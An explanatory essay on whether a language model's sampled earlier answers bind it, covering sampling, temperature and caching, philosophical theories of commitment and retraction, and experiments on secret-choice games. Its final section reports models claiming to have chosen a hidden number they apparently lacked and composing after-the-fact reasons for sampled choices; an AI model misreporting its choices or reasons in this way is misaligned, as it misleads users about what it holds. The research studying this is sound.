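# Whether a language model's sampled past outputs should count as its commitments

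## How a model's earlier answers are produced and read back

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chat assistants around these programs. An assistant's answer comes from a random draw among the continuations, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. At the next turn, the model takes in whichever answer was drawn, along with the rest of the conversation. When a person says something in conversation, others can usually expect her to defend it, act on it or take it back. Philosophers call this being committed to what one has said. It is unclear whether anything similar should hold for a language model, whose words come partly from chance, and that depends in part on how the model works.

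### From a text to a draw

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) distinguishes the bare model, which only continues text, from the system around it, which manages the turns of a conversation. Talk about "the model" often conflates the two. In Shanahan's example, the system gives the model something like a play script, with a line introducing a human user and a knowledgeable AI agent, two sample exchanges, the user's actual question, and finally the agent's name with nothing after it. The most likely continuation is an answer. Developers now get most of this effect from post-training, which follows training on next-word prediction and turns a model into an assistant. Post-training changes which continuations are probable but not the procedure for producing them.

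Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, sets that procedure out step by step, with GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, as the worked example. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks; GPT-2-small has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Each token becomes a list of 768 numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands. The lists then pass through twelve layers. In every layer an operation called attention lets each position take in information from the positions before it, never from those after it, and a second operation reworks each position by itself. From the list at the last position the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

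$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a number that the operator sets from outside the model.

Up to this point nothing is random, and the same text and model give the same scores. The software then samples a token, which means it draws one at random using the probabilities from the formula, and appends it to the text. The calculation runs again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred draws, and each draw can change the probabilities for those that follow. The transcript is the text of the conversation so far, which the model reads before each new answer. Its length is limited (1,024 tokens in GPT-2-small, far more in current models), and in Pakniyat's formulation the oldest tokens drop out once the text exceeds the limit.

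### Temperature

Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and at temperature 1 the right word has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The log-odds of the right answer are the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, which equals the difference between the two words' scores. The formula divides every score by the temperature τ, so it also divides the log-odds by τ, and the probability of drawing the right answer becomes $1/(1+e^{-0.405/\tau})$.

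| Temperature | Log-odds after division | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no draw) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.203 | 0.55 |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the question and the two scores the model computed are the same in every row. An operator can still make the wrong answer come out 45 times in a hundred instead of 31 by raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar effect for open-ended choices. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1, models asked to pick travel destinations spread their picks more widely in all six experimental settings.

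The top row slightly overstates the certainty. Computers round numbers, and the rounded result depends on the order of operations, which depends on what else the processor is handling. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open models repeatedly on identical text and found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. The company Thinking Machines Lab, in an analysis quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's website, attributes most of the variation in commercial services to changing server load. Such a shift changes a greedy answer only when the two most likely options have almost equal probabilities, and 0.6 and 0.4 are too far apart for that. In the tests reported in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), fifty repetitions at temperature 0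 produced differently worded output about 1% to 7% of the time and output with a different meaning less than 1% of the time.

Many developers cannot set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, lists fourteen recent models that reject any request with a non-default temperature. These models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and they sample that reasoning token by token too. For a model that reasons first, "probability 0.6" can only mean that six in ten complete runs end in the right answer, because within a single run the reasoning may have made the last word almost certain. The table's arithmetic then no longer gives the effect of temperature, because temperature affects every draw in the reasoning as well as the answer.

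### The answer comes back as text

Language models have no built-in memory, as Hu, Ma and colleagues explain in *SwiftCache* (2026), so a chat is a sequence of independent requests. The system makes each request by joining the earlier content to the user's new message. Developers who follow Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* send the full conversation history every time. OpenAI likewise calls each request "independent and stateless" in its developer guide. It also offers to store the conversation on its servers, but the model still works from the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all of it as input at each turn.

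The source of the text therefore matters little to the calculation. Anthropic lets developers write earlier assistant messages themselves. Its newer models don't accept a half-written final message for Claude to continue, but they do accept invented earlier turns. If two transcripts match token for token, the model computes the same probabilities for the next answer, whether it sampled the earlier text or a developer inserted it.

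One component might look like a private memory. While it processes a text, a model computes for every token, at each layer, a "key" and a "value". These are two lists of numbers: later tokens use the keys to weigh how relevant each earlier position is, and they take information from the values. Serving software stores both in the key-value cache, so that it need not compute them again for each new token, and it can keep the cache from one turn to the next. But the cache holds nothing that the model and the text do not already determine. Attention only runs backwards, so a new token at the end leaves all the earlier keys and values as they were, and Pakniyat proves from this that continuing from the cache gives the same scores as processing the whole text afresh. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked the point on six small open models. They removed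 the cache, recomputed everything, and got the same thirty tokens from each model under greedy decoding. (The identity is exact as mathematics; on real hardware it holds to the last digit only if the operations run in the same order.)

Operators keep the cache because it saves time. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) estimates that fetching a stored cache for a text of 128,000 tokens is 38 to 2,100 times faster than recomputing it. Hu and colleagues found that reusing the cache in multi-turn conversations cut the wait for the first token of a reply from 0.72 to 0.11 seconds.

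Some recent hybrid models, such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Super, replace part of the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that each new token updates. This state is also a product of earlier text. But Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* that if a service carries the state forward, a passage can continue to affect later answers after someone has deleted it from the visible prompt.

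Hidden reasoning probably matters more, since it may contain the grounds for an answer. Anthropic's newer models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the transcript by default, while many of its older ones remove it. OpenAI made the same change with GPT-5.6. By default, its earlier models received their previous answers on later turns without the reasoning behind them. But according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude can use its earlier reasoning only if the developer sends it back unaltered, and the system drops it when the conversation moves to a model that cannot read it. A model may therefore receive the same follow-up question with its earlier reasoning or with only its earlier answer.

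### Three cases and a question

In the factual case, a user asks whether a certain bridge was complete before 1300. The model's one-word answer is right with probability 0.6, as in the table, but this time the model samples the wrong answer. Two turns later, when the user asks again or asks something that depends on the date, the wrong answer is part of the model's input.

In the arbitrary case, a user writing a story wants a name for a character, and Marta and Ines would serve equally well, so neither choice can be factually wrong. If the names are also equally probable, the log-odds between them are zero, and they stay equally probable at any temperature above zero. At temperature zero, a tie-breaking rule or a rounding error decides. But equally good names need not be equally probable, and a model may produce "Marta" nine times in ten for reasons unrelated to the story.

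If a model promises a user that it will send a reminder on Friday, that sentence concerns the speaker's future conduct. Between requests, the model computes nothing for that conversation, so nothing happens on Friday unless other software keeps a schedule and either sends the reminder itself or sends the model a new request.

In all three cases the earlier output can influence what comes later. Nobody disputes this, since the model computes every probability given the transcript. The question is whether the earlier output should also bind, meaning that it gives a reason to stand by it beyond any evidence it carries. An answer about the bridge may be some evidence about the bridge's age, and so a reason to give the same answer again. It binds only if there is a further reason to repeat it simply because the model gave it. An output can influence later answers without binding. For example,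 a typing error in the transcript can affect the next answer, but nobody has a reason to stand by it. What could make an answer different from a typing error in this respect depends on the sense of commitment one has in mind.

The way a model produces and rereads its answers only partly supports the view that they are not its commitments. One argument for that view is that outputs are random draws, so a model that stands by an earlier answer is standing by the result of chance. But the model itself sets the probabilities, and at temperature 0 the answer is not drawn at random, though it joins the transcript in the same way. The other argument is that the model has no special memory of why it produced an output, so it reads its earlier words much as it would read anyone else's. The statelessness of chat supports this argument. However, some systems now carry reasoning forward, and a model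 may be able to recover some of its earlier calculation when it processes the same text again, which only experiments can settle.

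## What it means to be committed to something one has said

### Influence, evidence and binding

Suppose the bridge was complete by 1290, so the right answer to the user's question was "yes", but the model sampled "no". That "no" can later influence the model, bind it, or serve as evidence, meaning that someone who learns of it should think some claim more or less likely. It can play some of these roles without the others.

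A user who has no view of her own and knows that such answers are right six times in ten should think "no" 60% likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Later she finds a record of tolls paid on the bridge in 1295. Such a record is, say, ten times as likely to exist if the bridge was complete before 1300 as if it was not, so the odds of "no" fall to 0.15 to 1, a probability of about 13%. The record outweighs the model's answer, and nobody should keep saying "no" because of that answer. But if the answer was also binding, the model would still owe the user something for having said "no", and it could not just switch to "yes" as if the question had never come up.

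Influence can disappear while the other two remain. In a long enough chat, the "no" drops out of the transcript and stops affecting the model, but the user who wrote it down still has her evidence. If the answer was binding, it presumably still is, just as a witness stays answerable for testimony she has forgotten giving. Influence can also persist without justification, as when a model's earlier answer makes it keep repeating "no" after reading the toll record. So an experiment can show that an earlier answer influences a model without showing whether the answer binds it. Whether it does depends on where commitments come from, and philosophers disagree about whether they come from the speaker's mind or from her dealings with other people.

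### Commitment as a state of mind

One view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces back at least to Kant, is that to assert something is to express a belief. Lies are a difficulty for this view, since a liar asserts what she does not believe. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish therefore based their account on the speaker's intention that her hearer take her words as a reason to think she has the belief. A liar can intend that, but someone who keeps repeating a denial with no hope of convincing anybody does not, and he still seems to be asserting something.

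Max Black and Donald Davidson made the weaker proposal that a person who asserts a claim represents herself as believing it. This would help to explain why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd although it could be true. But it is hard to say what "represents" means here, since an actor on stage also represents himself as believing things without leading the audience to conclude that he believes them.

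These accounts describe the moment of speaking, but they do not by themselves explain why a statement made on Monday should matter on Wednesday. If the belief is what carries over, the commitment lasts only as long as the belief does, so a speaker who changes her mind without telling anyone is no longer accountable for what she said.

Intentions seem better suited to last. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats them as stable commitments that constrain later choices. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, illustrates this with a diner who intends to order a vegetarian meal and then learns that everything on the menu except the pasta contains meat. The diner is under rational pressure to intend to order the pasta, even if he has told nobody about his plan. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized a similar idea around 1990. They defined a persistent goal as one that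 an agent gives up only once it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can.

A promise usually involves both an intention and a commitment. According to *Common Ground in Pragmatics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Barney tells Betty "I'll feed the cat", he expresses his intention to do it and also commits himself to doing it. Even if he never meant to feed the cat, he is still committed, so Betty can complain when it goes hungry.

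Designers of software agents had a more practical problem with mental states. One rule was that agent A may tell agent B something only if A believes it and can establish that B does not believe it. As *A dialogue model of belief* points out, a programmer may be unable to find out what A believes, let alone what A believes about B's beliefs. Many researchers therefore turned to commitments that anyone can identify from the conversation.

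### Commitment as a public record

The logician Charles Hamblin separated commitment from belief in his book *Fallacies* (1970). He wanted rules for fair argument, and he avoided the word "believed" because it suggested mental states. In Hamblin's account, a speaker who has to stay consistent needs a store of his earlier statements to check each new one against. Hamblin called this a commitment store. It works roughly like a list of the speaker's beliefs, but it "need not correspond with his real beliefs".

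A small game built on Hamblin's model, which *A dialogue model of belief* sets out in full, shows how a store works. Whatever a player states goes into his store. "No commitment" to a statement takes it out again. A player who hears "Why?" must either withdraw the statement or offer another from which it follows. If his opponent shows that something follows immediately from what he has already accepted, that goes into his store too, and he cannot withdraw it while he keeps the statements it follows from. Here is a guide talking to a visitor, with the visitor's questions left out:

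| Move | Guide's store afterwards |
|---|---|
| Guide: "The bridge was complete before 1300." | bridge before 1300 |
| Guide: "If so, it is older than the church." | bridge before 1300; if so, older than the church |
| Visitor shows that the bridge must be older than the church. | the same two, and: older than the church |
| Guide: "No commitment to its being older than the church." | the rules forbid this move |
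| Guide: "No commitment to its being complete before 1300." | if so, older than the church; older than the church |
| Guide: "No commitment to its being older than the church." | if so, older than the church |

Nothing in the right-hand column depends on what the guide thinks. He may have been guessing, or reciting a script he has never believed. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) accordingly treats commitment as something we infer from what people say and do in an exchange.

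The approach has a weakness that Walton noticed in Hamblin's own game. Nobody could win or lose the game, so a player could avoid committing to anything by answering "No commitment" to every question. Walton's remedy was to give each player a second, "dark-side" store of commitments that the others can only guess at. If a player disowns one of these, it moves into his open store, and he may not be able to withdraw it at once.

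Walton gives the example of Smith, who has often told his wife that family comes before work. When the day care centre rings to say his daughter is ill, he stays in his business meeting. His wife can hold his past statements against him, and she can also take his staying as a sign that he is really more committed to his job. The dark side makes the model more realistic, but it brings back some of the psychology that Hamblin wanted to leave out, since Walton allows that a commitment may be hidden even from the person who has it.

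### Commitment and entitlement

A commitment store contains the same entry for a guide who guesses that the bridge was complete before 1300 and a historian who says so after a year in the archives. Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, distinguishes commitment from entitlement. A speaker is committed to a claim if they have taken responsibility for it, and entitled to it if they have adequate grounds. The guide and the historian are equally committed to the claim, but only the historian is entitled to it.

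Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which every listener tracks what every speaker is committed and entitled to. When someone makes an assertion, a listener updates her score in three steps:

1. She adds the claim to the speaker's commitments, along with everything that she thinks follows from it.
2. She adds the claims that it gives him good but not conclusive reason to make.
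3. She strikes from his entitlements anything incompatible with what he is committed to.

The second step adds only to his entitlements. A red sky at night may entitle him to expect fine weather without committing him to it, because a falling barometer could be evidence against it.

Because of the third step, a speaker can be committed to two claims and entitled to neither. Brandom's example is someone who says that he will work in his office all day tomorrow and also that he will drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon. In another case, a microbiologist concludes from a patient's symptoms and exposure that a bacterium is *E. coli*, which does not hold a certain purple stain. She applies the stain and the sample turns purple. She now has two incompatible commitments, each of which she reached properly, and the scoring rules don't determine which one she should give up. Brandom counts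 his view's ability to describe her situation in its favour. Theories that define a belief by the behaviour it causes have difficulty explaining how she could hold both beliefs, since she cannot behave in both ways at once. She can have both commitments, though, just as a person can have two obligations and be unable to meet both.

Asserting something also benefits the speaker, because listeners treat his claim as good by default. They may repeat it and refer anyone who doubts it back to him. If somebody challenges him with an incompatible claim that is at least as well grounded, he loses this default and has to give reasons. None of this requires a particular inner state, but the speaker must be able to reason with what he says. According to Brandom, a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things commits itself to nothing, because it cannot use the sentence as a reason for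 anything or give a reason for it.

Philosophers understand this responsibility differently. For Charles Peirce and William Alston, a person who asserts something can be blamed if it turns out false. For Brandom and John MacFarlane, she takes on a duty to defend it. A speaker who meets one responsibility usually meets the other, but not always. A guide who guesses "yes" when asked about the bridge and happens to be right isn't to blame on Peirce's account, but he can't say how he knows. A historian misled by a skilful forgery can give excellent reasons for a false claim, and Peirce has to make an exception for a "sufficient excuse" to avoid blaming her. Speakers can also take on less responsibility by hedging. "Probably before 1300" needs a weaker defence than "before 1300", and a speaker whose evidence supports a claim only six times in ten would do better to include the "probably".

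Peter Pagin argues that a person can be committed to a claim without asserting it. Someone who solemnly declares that he is committed to the existence of black swans does commit himself, but he seems to have announced a commitment without asserting that black swans exist. Critics dispute the example. If it holds up, whether chatbots can make assertions is partly separate from whether anything they say can be binding.

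### Commitment to another person

The linguist Bart Geurts makes the other person part of the definition. His basic notion, as Harris sets it out, is a relation with three places:

$$C_{a,b}\,p$$

On this account, a speaker *a* who is committed to a hearer *b* to a proposition *p* owes it to *b* not to act in ways that conflict with *p* being true. *b* may therefore act on *p*, and may hold *a* responsible for the results if *p* turns out to be false. *a* can have such a commitment without realizing it. Assertions and promises both create commitments, but a promise also makes *p* a goal for the speaker to bring about. Beliefs and intentions are commitments in which *a* and *b* are the same person.

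Harris objects to that last point. Suppose a speaker tells a friend that the bridge was complete before 1300, and both later misremember him as saying the opposite. As far as Harris can tell, Geurts must say that the original commitment still stands. But it no longer affects what either of them does, because both will act on the false memory. Harris concludes that we have more reason to care what people believe about their commitments than about the commitments themselves.

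He also thinks that Geurts cannot describe ordinary misunderstandings. On Geurts's view, a speech act succeeds only if the hearer accepts it. But if someone predicts that she will be at a party and her hearer takes this as a promise, we want to say that she made a prediction and he misunderstood it. Geurts could reply that she only tried to make a prediction, but trying involves an intention, and Geurts hoped to do without intentions.

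Harris holds that to speak is to act on an intention to affect the hearer's mind, partly by letting the hearer recognise that intention. On this view, commitments come from the rational demands of doing things together. For example, two people might be baking a cake when one tells the other to cream the butter while secretly planning to do it himself. They share an intention to bake the cake through plans that fit together, so the other is entitled to rebuke him for deliberately making their plans clash. Harris explains assertion in the same way, except that the shared intention is to find things out.

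One reply on Geurts's behalf, still disputed, comes from child development. If communication depends on recognising intentions about other people's minds, children should not be able to communicate before they can reason about minds, yet they appear to do so. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, write that many researchers considered this puzzle solved but that it may be returning in full force. Harris relies on experiments without words, in which even infants seem to track what others believe, and suggests that older children fail the spoken versions because speech makes extra demands on them.

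A different reply starts from a case that Harris raises himself. A swindler only pretends to exchange information in good faith. He shares no intention with his victim, so he violates none of the demands of acting together, yet he is surely answerable for what he said. Harris falls back on the rule that it is wrong to deceive people about whether one is cooperating. The swindler is then answerable for his words because of what he led someone else to expect, which is much of what Geurts wanted. The case of the shared false memory also looks less damaging when compared to a debt. A debt that both parties misremember has no effect until somebody finds the written record, and then it matters again. In a chat with a language model, the transcript is usually available as that record.

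### Taking it back

People would be wise to say little if their commitments could never end. Walton and Erik Krabbe worked out in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) when a speaker may withdraw a statement and with what consequences. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe 1999) summarises and extends the result. They use "critical discussion" for an exchange in which each side seriously tries to convince the other. It starts when one person maintains a thesis and another doubts it, and it succeeds when one of them gives way. So every successful discussion ends in a retraction, of the thesis or of the doubt, and a person who never retracts, however good the arguments against him, is hardly a reasonable person to argue with. Discussants must also drop something when they find an inconsistency in their own position.

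Letting speakers take back what they said without consequence would be just as bad. Krabbe imagines someone who agrees that a witness is trustworthy, hears his partner build an argument on that admission, and then says that perhaps the witness is not trustworthy. His partner has wasted her effort. Krabbe therefore wants retraction to be possible but usually "a bit costly", to a degree that depends on what the speaker is taking back.

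| What the speaker takes back | Is it allowed? | Must she justify it? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her thesis | yes | no | she loses that discussion, or part of it |
| A reason she gave for it | yes, except in the strictest discussions | no | the argument it belonged to |
| Something she freely conceded | in looser discussions | no | sometimes further withdrawals |
| A shared presumption | yes | yes | she takes on the burden of proof |
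| A principle fixed for the discussion | no | does not arise | she has to leave the discussion |

In this vocabulary, a concession is a statement that a speaker lets the other side use but does not have to defend. The following exchange illustrates the second row. Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold, because John says it is in the almanac. When Olga asks what good the almanac is, Peter admits that it may not be much good and cites the weather reports instead. Olga then asks whether John can be trusted, but this no longer matters, because Peter gave up the whole argument that relied on John when he gave up the almanac. He keeps only his thesis and the new reason for it.

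The rules also vary with the purpose of the conversation. Walton notes that in an inquiry, where people try to prove something step by step from established premises, the aim is to make later retractions unnecessary, so the rules do not generally permit them. The rules can be looser when people are deliberating about what to do. Walton and Krabbe combined strict and permissive rules in one model. Most of the discussion follows the permissive rules, but if one speaker refuses to grant what the other thinks plainly follows from her position, the two argue that point under the strict ones. If she loses, she has to concede the point, and she can take the concession back only if she also gives up something that the winning argument rested on.

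Promises are harder to withdraw than assertions. In Krabbe's example, a man assures his partner that he will be home at six because guests are coming, then rings later to say that it will be more like ten. He needs a serious reason, since his partner has planned around him. Peter could give up on the almanac without explaining why because he was conceding a point to Olga, which the man is not doing. On Gary Watson's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a promise commits the speaker to bringing something about, while an assertion commits her to the claim's being defensible. Giving up a claim is therefore the proper response when it stops being defensible.

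Some philosophers treat retraction as part of what assertion is. MacFarlane pairs a rule to assert only what is true with a rule to retract an assertion that turns out to be untrue. Michael Rescorla's account has no rule about what one may assert, only rules about what happens afterward. A speaker who is challenged must defend the statement or retract it.

### Withdrawing a statement and giving up a belief

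Logicians have a separate theory of how an ideally rational person changes her mind. Its classic form is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents her beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that already contains everything that follows from it. Adding a sentence $P$ that is consistent with $K$ is called expansion:

$$K + P = \{\,Q : K \cup \{P\} \models Q\,\}$$

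The new set contains every $Q$ that follows from the old beliefs together with $P$. Removing a sentence, called contraction, is harder. *Belief Revision* explains that if two other members of $K$ jointly entail $P$, deleting $P$ alone achieves nothing, because those two still entail it. At least one of them must also be removed, and the theory's main problem is how to choose which to remove.

Likewise, the guide could not disown the claim about the church until he had given up one of the statements it followed from. Girle (1997) argues in *Belief Sets and Commitment Stores* that withdrawal from a commitment store and contraction of a belief set are essentially the same process. A point made by Isaac Levi, and adopted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, supports this idea. Nobody believes everything that follows from her beliefs, so her belief set must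 consist of what she is committed to believing. In Williams's *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, Beth insists that the butler is innocent but accepts several facts that together prove his guilt, so she is committed to the claim that he did it even though she does not believe it.

The two processes still differ in ways that matter here. The claim that the butler did it is in Beth's belief set from the start, whereas in a game like the guide's it enters her store only when her opponent points it out. A commitment store can also hold a contradiction until someone demands that the speaker resolve it. When Peter gave up the almanac, he could also no longer use his claims about John as reasons, although logic didn't require this. A contraction that kept as many beliefs as possible would have left those claims in place. Krabbe's rule makes sense only because Olga is there and needs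 to know which argument to answer.

This suggests the limits of Girle's claim. Contraction describes what a speaker must drop to keep her remaining statements consistent, but not whether she may drop it, whether she has to tell anyone, or what happens to the people who relied on it. A believer who contracts her beliefs correctly but tells no one has met all of AGM's requirements, even though her listeners may still be acting on what she told them last week.

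### Whether breaking a commitment has to cost something

In the talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, the computational linguist Schlangen (2025) offers a test: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." The consequences depend on the context and range from causing mild annoyance to losing status or even one's freedom. Krabbe's discussion gives the test some support. He writes that concessions would be practically meaningless if speakers could take back any of them at will and without repercussions.

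The consequences of failing to meet a commitment need not be punishments in the ordinary sense. On Brandom's account, a speaker who cannot answer a proper challenge loses only the authority he claimed by speaking. His listeners stop treating his word as a reason to repeat the claim. This change takes place in their scores, so it happens even if the speaker doesn't care about it or never finds out. In Walton and Krabbe's model, the speaker may lose the argument.

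There are also commitments that no one can enforce. Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will scatter her ashes at sea, and no one else ever learns of the promise. Most people would say that he is still bound after she dies, perhaps more than usual. Schlangen could answer that the man is at least the kind of being that others can hold to account, even if nobody will in this case. That is reasonable, but it changes the test from one about the commitment to one about the speaker. His wider argument also needs this version of the test, since he holds that people are open to sanction because they have reasons to care for themselves, and that chatbots have no such reasons.

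The diner with his vegetarian plan is a different kind of exception. If he forgets the plan and orders the beef, he may have been irrational, but he has wronged nobody and nobody will object. Schlangen could reply that he was only talking about commitments to others. For those, it seems right that breaking the commitment must change what others may expect of the speaker or hold against her, which is a weaker version of his claim. He would need a further argument to show that the change must also hurt her.

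### Lasting beliefs and the freedom to revise

A speaker who forgets on Tuesday everything she thought on Monday could not be committed in Bratman's sense, or in Cohen and Levesque's, because they take the commitment to be a lasting intention. The belief accounts require a belief, or the appearance of one, when she speaks. It has to last only if it is supposed to keep her committed afterwards. Harris requires an intention at the time of speaking and a joint activity that is still going on. For Hamblin, Brandom and Geurts, her forgetting makes no difference to what she is committed to. Hamblin requires a record, Brandom requires listeners who keep score and a speaker who can give and use reasons, and Geurts requires a hearer who may rely on her. A system without lasting beliefs therefore fails some of these tests but might pass others.

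A speaker can also give up a claim without breaking her commitment to it. On the accounts that give commitment the largest role in argument, a speaker who openly withdraws a statement she can no longer defend has done what the commitment required. She breaks it if she contradicts the statement and carries on as though she had never made it, or if she refuses either to defend it or to withdraw it. So even if the model's "no" about the bridge was binding, the model had no reason to repeat it once the user produced the toll record. It owed her a "yes" and an acknowledgment that its earlier answer was wrong.

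## What a sampled answer shows about the model's beliefs and choices

Some accounts of commitment depend on what a speaker had in mind when she spoke. A guide who says that the bridge was not complete before 1300 usually believed this already, so his listeners learn what he believes. When a model is asked whether the bridge was complete before 1300 and answers "no", this may likewise show that it was already more likely to answer "no" than "yes", or it may show only the result of a random draw.

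### Twenty Questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, raised this doubt with the game of Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking up to twenty yes/no questions. When a person asks a chat assistant to think of an object, they argue, the assistant produces each answer on the spot, consistent with its earlier answers, rather than picking an object and keeping to it. They describe the objects that still fit as "in superposition", and every new answer rules some of them out.

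Many chat services let the user regenerate the last reply, which offers a simple way to check whether the assistant had chosen an object in a game of twenty questions. Suppose the player gives up and asks for the object, and the assistant names a teapot. If she regenerates that reply, the assistant will sometimes name a different object, such as a kettle, that fits all the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues hold that this could not happen if the assistant had really thought of an object at the start. That does not quite follow, because random sampling could also produce a different name even if the model had already made a choice. Ruling this out requires knowing what the model could have stored before the reveal.

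*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with only the public chat to go on cannot leave more than one secret word possible and also answer from a fixed word. Suppose two words both fit the chat so far, and the player asks about a letter that only one of them contains. The rules require "yes" if that word is the secret and "no" if the other is. But the model computes the probabilities for its reply from the chat and the question, which are the same in both cases, so the probabilities are the same too and cannot make both "yes" and "no" certain.

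A model that has not chosen a secret number could still play a faultless guessing game. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, studied Bulls and Cows, in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digit and tells the player, after each guess, how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. They simulated a host that has no number and instead scores each guess against a random number that fits its earlier answers. A simulated player needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both this host and an honest one. So even perfectly consistent answers are no evidence that the host had chosen a number.

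Current assistants do not play nearly that well. In five games that Kocakir and Ugurdag played against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026, the assistant claimed every time to have chosen a number, and it contradicted itself in every game, first somewhere between the fourth and seventh turn. (The contradictions alone would not prove that it had no number, since a host with a number can also miscount digits.)

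### A secret choice among ten numbers

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both models have public weights, so he could read their probabilities before sampling an answer. He showed each model ten numbers labelled 0 to 9 and told it to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". The testing software itself wrote the "DONE" and the answers to the five yes/no questions that followed. At six points in the game, the software copied the conversation, asked in the copy which option the model had chosen, and recorded the probability of each label.

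The reports spread over the ten options. In a second version, the opening instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8," and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. When Shkolnikov asked for the number instead of its label, both models got it right in all 160 cases. He also let a model sample a choice and put the result into the transcript. The model's later preference followed that choice in about 99% of the branches.

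The spread comes from sampling. Suppose a hundred runs of the first version produce identical transcripts, token for token, up to the word "DONE". The model's internal state depends only on its weights and the transcript, so it is the same in every run. When the user then asks for the choice, the model samples "7" in some runs and "3" in others. The first group could not have held a hidden 7 and the second a hidden 3, because the two groups were identical before the question.

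Strictly, this rules out only hidden choices that differ between runs. All hundred runs might contain the same hidden choice, say 7, while the final draw often produces a different number. The second version of the game makes this unlikely. Both models almost always reported a choice that was in their context, so a hidden 7 should have received most of the probability. But a number in the text may be easier to retrieve than one that exists only in the model's internal calculations, so I think this is good evidence against a shared hidden choice, but not proof.

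Models that reason before they reply are also an exception. If a model writes "I'll take 7" in its hidden reasoning and the system keeps that reasoning for later turns, the runs do differ, and the choice is as real as one written on a note and kept in a drawer. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that this helps only if the model writes the number in its reasoning.

Shkolnikov's experiment also changes how to read an earlier result. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) played a similar game and asked the model after every turn, in a separate copy of the chat, which target it had selected. GPT-4o's reported target changed on 43% of turns when the options were numbers. They concluded that the model's hidden goal was drifting. Shkolnikov got similar changes when the transcript contained no choice and almost none when it did. On his reading, the model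 had no hidden goal, and its answers changed because each new question lengthened the text and so produced new probabilities. Some of the changes in his own game were reasonable, because two of the five scripted answers ruled out options until only one was left.

Luo and colleagues reduced the changes by training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, with a penalty for moving away from its first reported probabilities. The share of turns on which its target changed fell from 37% to 14%. This training makes the model's tendency steadier, but does not let it choose differently in two games that begin with the same text.

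Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. When the transcript contained only a choice, they produced an explanation that fitted it. In a control, he also supplied a reason in advance (the option was even-numbered), and they repeated it. If a model samples the name "Marta" for the user's character and then explains that the name suits a baker's daughter, it may have composed the explanation after sampling the name. The experiment does not settle whether a model can ever report its real reasons.

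When the answer is arbitrary, as with a name, it is fairly clear that the model has not chosen a particular name before one is sampled. It has a tendency towards certain names, which is the same in every run with the same transcript. Once a name such as "Marta" is sampled, it exists in the transcript.

### When the draw goes against the model's ranking

A question of fact is different, because the model may strongly favour one answer before sampling and still sample a different one. Shkolnikov tested this by asking yes/no questions about how often some event, such as a part going offline, occurred in a twenty-line equipment log. He recorded which answer had the higher probability and then let the software sample one. Some of the sampled answers were false even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

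How often this can happen depends on the sampling rule as well as the model. Besides temperature, operators commonly use rules that remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes two such rules. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*. If *p* is 0.95 and the right answer has probability 0.97, the set contains only that answer, so the model can never give the wrong one.

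In Shkolnikov's experiment, the sampling rule left the false answer available in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false. In the other cases, none were, because the rule had removed the false answer even though the model had assigned it some probability.

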